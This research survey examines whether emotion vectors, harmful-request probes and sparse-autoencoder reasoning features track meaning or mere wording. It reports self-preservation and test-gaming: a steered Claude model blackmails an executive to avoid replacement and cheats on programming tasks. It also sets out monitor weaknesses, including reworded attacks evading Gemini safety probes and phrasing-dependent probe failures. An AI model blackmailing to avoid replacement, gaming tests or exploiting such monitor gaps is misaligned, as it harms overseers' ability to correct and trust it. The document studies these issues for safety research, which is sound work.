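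Perfect separation in the first few layers fits this explanation well. Keeman compares the early result to the fast route by which the brain is thought to register a threat before identifying it. But a few layers of attention may be enough to collect words like "withdrawal" and "urn", while working out that a brother has robbed his niece probably takes more layers. Each activation vector also contains at least 2,048 numbers, so a probe trained on 192 texts can exploit almost any consistent difference between the groups, including one writer's habits. Cross-validation guards against memorising individual stories, but the probe could still learn how Keeman writes neutral ones.

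This does not show that the probes respond only to vocabulary. Averaged word vectors fell well short of perfect separation in Barenholtz's tests, though the task there was to identify which emotion a story conveyed, which is harder than detecting whether it conveyed any. Keeman's near-perfect scores were for separating emotional stories from neutral ones. If a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on that task, very little would be left for meaning to explain, whereas a score of 0.70 would leave a great deal. The texts are public, and the classifier would take minutes to train.

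### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's researchers studied a much larger model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. They averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token so that the emotion had time to become apparent. The vector for emotion $e$ is that average minus the average over all emotions:

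$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

The researchers noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected these vectors, so they also removed the directions in which activations varied most on neutral transcripts.

The vectors were tested on twelve user messages, each written to evoke one emotion without naming it. One user's dog has died after fourteen years, and another has lost a job and received an eviction notice. The matching vector generally responded strongly. This is a looser test of keyword removal than Keeman's, because it has only one message per emotion and several messages describe feelings in other words. For example, the user in the "angry" message wants to scream, and the one in the "guilty" message feels terrible.

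The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the colon just before Claude's reply. The values there correlated more strongly with the values during the reply (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The "loving" vector rose on all twelve messages, presumably because Claude was about to be kind. So when the user's text contains no emotion words, an emotion vector can respond partly because the model is about to write some. An auditor who wants to know what the model has understood about the user should also measure the vectors on the user's words.

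Sofroniew and colleagues admit that their vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories, and that the method "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". The vectors arrange emotions from pleasant to unpleasant, but the researchers expected simple word embeddings to do much the same, so this arrangement is not evidence that the vectors respond to more than words.

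A probe can do well on text like its training data and still fail on other text. The researchers trained a second kind of probe to detect emotions that a character feels but may not show. In new dialogues of the same kind, when the character was hiding the feeling, the probe picked the right emotion out of fifteen 76 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotion in them. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. The original vectors passed this check, as the passages they found illustrated the right emotions. Keeman's probes have not been checked this way.

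The choice of stories also matters, as van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. They rebuilt the vectors in two smaller models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using two sets of stories, one written by each model. In both models and with both sets, the main direction of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with correlations that peaked between 0.72 and 0.83. The second direction was supposed to match ratings of intensity. Its correlation with those ratings was at most 0.21 when the vectors were built from Apertus's stories, but reached 0.41 and 0.45 when they were built from Gemma's. The models and emotions were the same, so the difference has to come from how the stories were written.

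A vector can pick out the right passages and still be misleading about where in them the emotion lies. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the token with the highest activation is seldom the emotion word itself, which on its own would count against the idea that the vectors detect words. But that token often isn't in the part of the passage that conveys the emotion either, so an auditor should be wary of interpreting a vector from the token where it activates most.

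### Changing one digit

A stricter test in the Claude study avoids most of these problems by changing only a number. One template reads "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from safe to dangerous doses (Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol). In another, the user reports feeling great and having no pain left after taking either 1000 or 8000 mg, and asks for help getting more.

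At that digit, activation of the "terrified" vector did not differ systematically between doses in Claude's early layers. The difference grew in later layers and was largest just before the reply, where the dangerous dose produced higher activation.

This result is much harder to explain by vocabulary than the one from Keeman's pairs. Both versions have the same words, topic, length and layout, so a list of emotional words would score them the same. Barenholtz concedes that averaged word vectors cannot be tested on such pairs. The only emotional wording ("great", "all my pain is gone") points away from fear. The timing also suggests that more than vocabulary is involved. Separation was complete within a few layers in Keeman's experiment, where the vocabulary differed, but here the difference took most of the network to develop. Different models and methods could explain some of that contrast.

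The digit itself may still be a cue. Claude could have learned that large numbers next to a drug's name tend to appear in frightening texts, without working out that the dose is dangerous. Several variations would help to test this:

- Changing the unit to micrograms turns 8000 into a trivial dose, so a response to the dose should disappear while a response to the large number should remain.
- Writing "sixteen 500 mg tablets" gives the dangerous dose without a large number.
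- A message about how many dollars the user has left reverses the direction, since fear should increase as the number falls.

A feature that passed all three would be hard to dismiss as a detector of alarming numbers, but it might still track danger rather than fear. The user in the second template is cheerful, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the response as the model's assessment of the situation, not of the user's feelings. Such a feature may be just as useful to an auditor looking for risky conversations, but the label "terrified" would be slightly wrong.

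The researchers also tested the opposite case, in which the emotion word is present but the emotion is not. When a user said they were *not* feeling an emotion, the matching vector still responded to the emotion word in early layers, about as strongly as when the user did feel it. In late layers, the response to the denied emotion fell almost to zero. A detector built on an early layer would therefore raise false alarms on denials, which is one of the clearer reasons to prefer a later layer. The best depth seems to vary, though. Van der Ben and colleagues found that pleasantness was easiest to read in the first half of Gemma but only emerged in the second half of Apertus.

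### What steering adds

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect Claude's behaviour by adding them to its activations in a fictional scenario. Claude plays an AI assistant that learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test and didn't try to blackmail the executive.

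Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the usual activation size raised this to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant. In programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strengthened it.

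Steering alone can't show whether the vector represents desperation or only the word, but the steered text provides some evidence that it represents more than the word. The vector raises the probability that Claude will write "desperate", "urgent" or "bankrupt", so if it did nothing else, the steered model's text should be full of such language. In the programming example that the researchers print, however, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated while writing calm, workmanlike prose with no sign of distress. A direction that only promoted desperate words seems unlikely to have this effect, though it might change the model's choices through the associations of those words without any of them appearing.

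To test whether the "desperate" vector increases blackmail and cheating because of the word itself, researchers could build a second vector from sentences that mention the word without describing anyone in that state, such as dictionary entries. They could then subtract what the two vectors share from the first vector and steer with the remainder. If the remainder still increased blackmail and cheating, the word itself could not be responsible.

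## Do probes for harmful requests detect harm or alarming wording?

Probes for harmful requests flag user messages that seem to ask for something dangerous. They take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and they often score high on standard benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes on Llama 3.1 8B with F1 scores (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 99 per cent on one benchmark and 83 and 84 per cent on two others. It concludes that the model already holds safety-relevant information in linearly separable form. The scores support this only weakly. A linear probe on this model needs about 4,000 weights and these probes have 12.6 million, so they could have learned a much more complicated boundary. Harmful and harmless requests in a benchmark also tend to come from different authors, so they differ in many ways besides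 harm.

### From 99 per cent to zero

Wang and colleagues tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using the last layer's activation at the last token. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

They then tested the probes on collections not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table shows the range of accuracy, in per cent, across the seven models.

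| Harmful training prompts | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Each new collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of prompts that the probe flags. A probe that classified every unfamiliar text as harmless would score zero there and 100 per cent on Dolly. A badly placed threshold could therefore explain some of the collapse, but not all of it, because in six of the seven models the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful HarmBench prompts. For the larger Gemma model, the rates were 10 per cent and zero. A probe that had only lost its signal would flag both at about the same rate. These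 probes were probably responding to some other property that the harmful training prompts had and the HarmBench prompts lack. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the activations contain information about harm.

The probes may have been responding to sentence form. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do very well on the training collections and miss nearly everything in HarmBench and AdvBench. However, Dolly also contains many questions, and the probes flagged at most 21 per cent of its prompts. They may have learned something narrower, such as the phrasing of how-to questions.

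Probing a different layer didn't help much. On AdvBench, probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models scored between 23 and 46 per cent. Other types of classifier failed similarly on a later test. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. But all these probes learned from the same kind of paired collections, so the training data could equally be at fault.

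### The same sentence with the harm removed

A simple classifier based on counts of single words and short word sequences scored between 84 and 100 per cent on familiar data, and usually above 95, so vocabulary alone was enough to do well there. The paper does not report the classifier's scores on the new collections where the probes failed. If the classifier had failed there too, that would have been stronger evidence that the probes rely on wording.

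The next experiment directly tested whether the probes depended on phrasing, using GPT-4o's harmless rewrites such as "How to make a bread". GPT-4o was told to replace dangerous words with ones that looked or sounded similar. Across three models and several pairs of training collections, the probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased those requests, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of the paraphrases as harmless.

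For Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench, the shares that the probe flagged as harmful were:

| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | about 99% | not tested |
| **Harmless request** | 79% | 4% |

Removing the harm lowered the share of requests flagged by about 20 percentage points, and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 75. Phrasing therefore mattered much more than harm in this comparison, but there is no result for harmful requests in new phrasing. If the probe flagged only 4 per cent of those too, it would be detecting little besides phrasing. A figure of 90 per cent would mean that it detects harm quite well but also raises false alarms on a familiar style.

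The paper is inconsistent about its scoring. One caption says accuracy stayed high on the rewritten requests, but the table above it shows that accuracy fell sharply. The numbers make sense only if "harmless" was scored as the correct answer, since otherwise paraphrasing would have made harmless requests look more dangerous.

The rewriting may also have exaggerated the effect. Words that look alike can share tokens, as "coffee" and "coffin" do. Some replacements were nonsense, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", though the paraphrasing step probably repaired some of this. The models can evidently recognise harm when asked, since they classified 96.5 to 100 per cent of the prompts in the original collections correctly. The paper gives no such result for the rewritten requests, which would have shown whether they still seemed harmful to the models.

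### Harmless questions with alarming words

The last experiment took its texts from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test for models that refuse harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones. An early version of Llama 2, for example, refused a question about where to buy a can of coke. XSTest has 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two senses or a figure of speech, such as making someone "explode with laughter". Others have a harmless target ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The rest include questions about definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

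With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of these questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. GPT-4 fully refused 6 per cent. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models are too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions as harmful. Alarming words are the likely cause, but every XSTest prompt is a question, so a probe trained on harmful questions and harmless commands might flag them just because they are questions. The paper doesn't say which datasets the probes in this test were trained on.

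XSTest also includes 200 harmful prompts made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Wang and colleagues used only the harmless prompts. Suppose a probe flags 60 per cent of them. If it also flags 60 per cent of the harmful prompts, it is responding to what the two versions share. If it flags 95 per cent, it is detecting some of the harm and may mainly need a higher threshold.

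None of the training sets in these experiments deliberately paired harmful requests with harmless ones in the same phrasing, so training did not penalize a probe for relying on phrasing. The experiments show convincingly that probes trained this way are unreliable, but they don't show what a probe could learn from better examples.

### Harm apart from refusal

Harm is also easy to confuse with refusal, because safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. For Llama 2, the paper reports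 a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The harmless requests that a model refused are the most informative. XSTest suggests that models often refuse such requests because of alarming words, so a detector of alarming words should group them with harmful requests. Instead, their representations at the last token of the request were closer to those of other harmless requests. Harmful requests that the model accepted are weaker evidence because they presumably share much of their vocabulary with other harmful requests.

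Zhao and colleagues also steered the models while asking whether a harmless request, such as making a cake, could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so the two directions have different effects. But a direction for alarming words might also produce "Certainly", since it could make the model process the request as if it contained such words and therefore classify it as harmful.

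A detector based on the harmfulness groups gives some evidence of invariance to wording. On requests reworded to persuade the model to comply, it was right 75 per cent of the time for Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along a harm direction at the position the detector reads from depended on which token ended the instruction.

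Models may also have no single direction for harm. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers add that harmfulness directions can vary between categories of risk. A probe trained on one collection's categories could then fail on another's even if it had learned nothing about phrasing, which could also explain some of the near-zero scores.

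### Commands, questions and statements

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested sentence form more directly. They started with 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless commands on related topics, and had a model rewrite each one in seven other forms, including questions and statements. They trained a probe on 70 per cent of the original commands and tested it on the other 30 per cent in all eight forms. Accuracy was about 70 per cent on every form.

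The training data contained only commands, so it gave the probe no basis for associating sentence form with harm. The harmless commands also resembled the harmful ones, which probably explains much of the gap between the probe's 70 per cent accuracy and the 98 per cent or more in Wang and colleagues' familiar tests. The probe was no less accurate on unfamiliar sentence forms, and Klerings and colleagues conclude that the internal representation of harmful intent is stable. The stability is clear, but the rewritten requests presumably kept most of their content words, so a detector of dangerous vocabulary could have been just as stable.

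Refusal was much less stable. The researchers counted a harmful request as successful if the model complied at least once in ten attempts. Across 16 models, the success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the most successful sentence form than for commands.

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced part of this to an SAE feature labelled as responding to commands. The model had answered some harmful requests that were not phrased as commands. Strengthening the feature made it refuse all of them, while strengthening random features made it refuse only 18 per cent. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66 per cent of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on their form. When the researchers weakened the feature on harmful commands, 23 per cent of the refusals turned into answers, most of them harmless. Refusal therefore seems to depend on both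 harm and command form. An auditor who looked for a harm detector among the features with the largest effect on refusal could find a command detector instead.

The likely source is the training data. In three open collections used to turn models into assistants, commands made up 59 to 87 per cent of the final sentences in prompts, depending on the training stage. Training a model with safety examples in varied forms reduced the success rate for its worst form from 85 to 8 per cent. But the rate for commands rose from zero to 23 per cent, possibly because the model now saw fewer safety examples in that form.

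A forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, is more sceptical. It uses a direction built from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course". Across 20 scenarios and nine models, whether a text was a command or a statement affected its position along this direction about eight times as much as whether it was harmful. This is weak evidence about probes for harm, because the direction was built without any information about harm.

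The post then builds a second direction from pairs of commands that differ in harm, finds that sentence form still dominates, and suggests that harm may not lie along any single direction. But it uses principal component analysis, which normally starts by subtracting the average difference between the pairs. That average is what the harmful requests would have in common, so subtracting it could have removed any harm direction.

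### Probes trained on varied data

Better negative examples can greatly reduce a probe's false alarms. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) kept the same classifier but added matched harmless texts to its training data. This cut false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 95 to 11 per cent in familiar applications.

More varied sources seem to help too. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 benchmarks and tested each probe on one left out of its training. Its linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B ranked HarmBench's harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.81. For the same model, Wang and colleagues' probes flagged only 7.5 or 29 per cent of HarmBench. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the first result shows that a linear probe can often distinguish these requests from harmless ones without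 having been trained on them.

Adding an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the AUROC on HarmBench to 0.91. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well across benchmarks. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

Other detectors have done well on unfamiliar data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.91 on real conversations for probes trained on artificial ones. These probes look for situations in which a mistake could do serious harm, a broader category than harmful requests. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors trained on seven collections using activations from every layer. Their F1 scores averaged about 86 per cent. They also outperformed specialised safety models on a benchmark the detectors had not been trained on, which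 Jiao and colleagues take as a sign that the detectors haven't memorised surface patterns. The comparison can't establish that, because the safety models may also rely on surface patterns.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed error rates. The team, at Google DeepMind, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now monitor Gemini. The training data included harmless security questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The table compares the main probe with a simpler linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt and classified it. The second column shows whether the probes were trained on the same general kind of text as the test prompts, though they were never trained on the test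 prompts themselves.

| | In training? | Main probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | yes | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | yes | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | no | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | | |
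| Short attacks | yes | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | yes | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | no | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by a model | no | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The harmless security questions serve much the same purpose as XSTest. The main probe flagged 6.7 per cent of them, far fewer than the 40 to 80 per cent in Wang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions, and the main probe had trained on questions similar to the security ones, but the result shows that a probe doesn't have to flag every text that sounds like an attack.

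The linear probe missed nearly every attack inside a very long prompt, mostly because of how it combines token scores rather than because of wording. It averages the scores over all the tokens, and these prompts can contain hundreds of thousands, so a short malicious request barely changes the average. The main probe uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens and missed only 3 per cent, although neither probe was trained on long prompts.

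The reworded attacks are the hardest test of invariance in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each attack into a longer text, and an automatic check confirmed that the new version still drew a harmful response. The main probe missed 42.5 per cent of these, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Some may be hard for any reader to recognise, but the gap suggests the probe still depends partly on an attack's phrasing. Kramár and colleagues compare their probes only with language models and other probes, so it is unclear how much of the main probe's success on the other rows also depends on vocabulary.

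## Do sparse autoencoder features track reasoning or its stock phrases?

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so its features can't pick up the quirks of a labelled dataset as a probe for harmful requests can. But researchers still have to decide which of its thousands of features to trust, and they often do so by comparing two labelled collections of text. To find features for reasoning, they compare ordinary text with chains of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write before answering. Chains of thought are full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "first, I need to", so this comparison can select a feature for these phrases as easily as a feature for reasoning.

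Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen this way in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They used six open models and 22 configurations, most of which differ in model, layer or collection of reasoning texts. None of the features they examined in detail met their definition of a reasoning feature. This is good evidence against the usual way of choosing features, but the definition is so strict that the failures don't show that SAEs miss reasoning altogether.

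### Choosing candidates by contrast

The reasoning texts came from two collections. One, s1K, contains 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The other, General Inquiry, contains 6,000 questions from many subjects with written-out reasoning. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

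$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_R^2 + s_N^2}{2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the feature's average scores on reasoning and ordinary texts, and $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the corresponding standard deviations. This form of $s$ is for groups of equal size. A $d$ of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates.

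Even the best candidates were modest detectors, with an average $d$ ranging from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations. For one model and layer, Ma and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.67, which means a reasoning text outscored an ordinary one only about two times in three.

In the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the two collections' lists of 100 candidate features also had only 11 to 32 features in common. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both lists, so many of the candidates probably track something specific to one collection, such as mathematical notation or a habit of phrasing.

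### Adding three tokens to ordinary text

If a feature responds to reasoning, inserting a few words typical of reasoning into an unrelated text shouldn't activate it. To test this, Ma and colleagues found the ten tokens on which each candidate feature activated most strongly and inserted three of them into ordinary 64-token texts. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace random words. They also inserted pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and tokens with their usual context.

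They measured each effect as Cohen's $d$ between 500 altered texts and 500 unaltered ones, and kept the largest effect for each feature. If that effect is statistically significant, the feature counts as token-driven when $d$ is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 up to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 up to 0.5. All other features are called context-dependent. The table shows the percentage of candidates in each category, with the range across layers and collections.

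| Model | Token-driven ($d \geq 0.8$) | All three levels ($d \geq 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54 | 45–83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66 | 72–90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46 | 59–77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37 | 67–83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8 | 43–46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2 | 43–56 |

In the paper's main result, 45 to 90 per cent of candidate features activate after the injection. That range combines all three levels and covers only the 14 main configurations, which use the first three models in the table. Across all 22 configurations, including two that rank the candidates by other measures, the range is 43 to 96 per cent.

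"Activate" overstates the effect at the weakest level. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means that an altered text outscores an unaltered one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Under the strictest threshold, between 23 and 66 per cent of features in the main configurations still count as token-driven, but very few do in the two Gemma 2 models.

The injection can raise mean activation nearly as much as real reasoning text does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate features' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the injection and 558 on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the injection moved the median just over a third of the way to its level on reasoning text. A few very large activations account for much of the rise in the mean.

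The injection compares only two of the four kinds of text in a full test, those with the usual words but not the concept and those with neither. It therefore measures the effect of the words but not of the meaning. A feature that responded to both reasoning and the word "wait" would count as token-driven, and Ma and colleagues did not test such features with paraphrases. They also compared the altered texts with untouched ones instead of texts containing three random tokens, so some of the increase could come from disrupting the text.

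### A search for counterexamples

A harder test then covered at most 20 of the context-dependent features from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases meant to keep the reasoning while changing the wording.

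A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search ended after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then judged whether the feature tracked reasoning.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. Another 126 features from the remaining configurations also failed. The published examples come from Gemma 3 4B:

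| What the feature seems to detect | A text without reasoning that activates it |
|---|---|
| The phrase "First, I need to" | Someone looks for a suitcase on a luggage carousel |
| "Separately" and "individually" in a series of steps | Someone packs china for a house move |
| "I" followed by "need" or "should" | Someone checks whether the car tyres need air |

Paraphrasing the text often stopped the same features from firing. One feature had fired on a solution to a problem about sharing 17 sweets between two children, which began "First, I should consider the division itself". It did not fire on a version that did the same division without "I" or "should".

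Some counterexamples are less convincing. In one text that supposedly contains no reasoning, a prisoner needs to hide before the guards return, reach a ventilation shaft and open the grate with a knife. Many people would call this kind of planning a form of reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. A passage in which the writer works out how to answer a question about AI ethics became a statement that the main risks arise during data collection. The paper describes no check by human readers, and the model that wrote the counterexamples also made the final judgement.

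Features found by other methods can have similar problems. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer. Many fired on the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. Others fired on the verb that introduced the answer or on tokens that began a new step. These features track the layout of a worked solution, which a wrong or meaningless solution could share.

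### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features for stock phrases. They write the activation for a reasoning text as the sum of a stable cue and a variable remainder:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$, which might stand for the word "wait", appears in every reasoning text with strength $a$. The remainder $g$ is random and differs from text to text, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. It spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Its expected energy, or squared length, is 1 for any $k$, so each of these directions gets less energy as $k$ grows.

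The SAE has to describe $h$ with a list of feature activations $z$. It chooses the list that minimises

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features. $W$ is the dictionary, which in this model has exactly one entry for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles. The best value for each entry then depends only on $x_i$, the part of $h$ that lies along it:

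$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

Anything smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero, and anything larger shrinks by $\lambda/2$. The cue is a single component, so if it is large enough it survives with strength $a - \lambda/2$. The remainder consists of many small components, most of which fall below the threshold once $k$ is large. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy that survives from the remainder is at most

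$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Because $u^2$ is proportional to $k-1$, this limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. Suppose the cue and the remainder start with equal energy ($a = b = 1$) and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The cue then keeps three-quarters of its strength, but if the remainder covers 16 directions, at most 48 per cent of its energy survives. The limit drops to 1.4 per cent with 100 directions and to less than a millionth with 400.

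The model leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments. Some current SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising activation size. A second theorem covers these SAEs, but the decline is much slower. With 20 active features and a remainder spread over 1,000 directions, the theorem still allows about a third of the energy to survive.

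A more important simplification is the assumption that different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. The remainder averages zero, so the simplified model has no direction that is active whenever someone revises a plan, whatever the wording. If a real language model had such a direction, it would belong to the stable part of the sum, and the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem shows that a sparsity penalty favours whatever is stable and simple, which could be a word or a concept depending on the language model.

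### Could any feature have passed?

The search for counterexamples shows that failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind for a feature, and the search needed only three successes of each kind. Suppose a feature errs on 10 per cent of texts with reasoning and 10 per cent of texts without it. Gemini would find three counterexamples of each kind about four times in five, even if it knew nothing about the feature when writing them. Many useful detectors have higher error rates, including some of the probes built for Gemini.

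However, most features failed much faster. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give figures, 75 per cent failed within two rounds. For these features, at least three attempts out of a maximum of ten succeeded for each kind of error, by a wide margin in activation. An attacker who knows which tokens activate a feature most should do better than chance, but such quick failures suggest that these features depend heavily on phrasing, and they are stronger evidence of this than the fact that no feature passed.

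A positive control would have made the zero easier to interpret. The same search could be run on features that seem to track meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature that also fires on descriptions in other languages. If those features also failed, we would learn little from the test about reasoning in particular.

It may also be wrong to expect a single feature for reasoning. Deduction, planning and changing one's mind have little in common, and a model might represent each with a combination of features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

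Backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another, provides some evidence for a combination. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the six models in Ma and colleagues' study. They built a direction from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked. Adding it made the model backtrack more, although the direction did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but".

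The same direction was a poor detector of backtracking. It was active in many places where the model did not backtrack and sometimes inactive where it did. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. If so, each signal could fail a test of single features while the combination tracked backtracking well. But the researchers measured the effect of steering mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm" in the output, so their evidence also relies partly on stock phrases.

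### What steering adds

Ma and colleagues also strengthened three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, and tested the model on difficult questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice science test.

| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

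The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but two of the GPQA scores fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The steering probably disrupted the model's output in general, since it added each feature at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. The experiment tested only three features at one layer and one strength, with no comparison with random directions, so it can't show whether the features play any part in reasoning.

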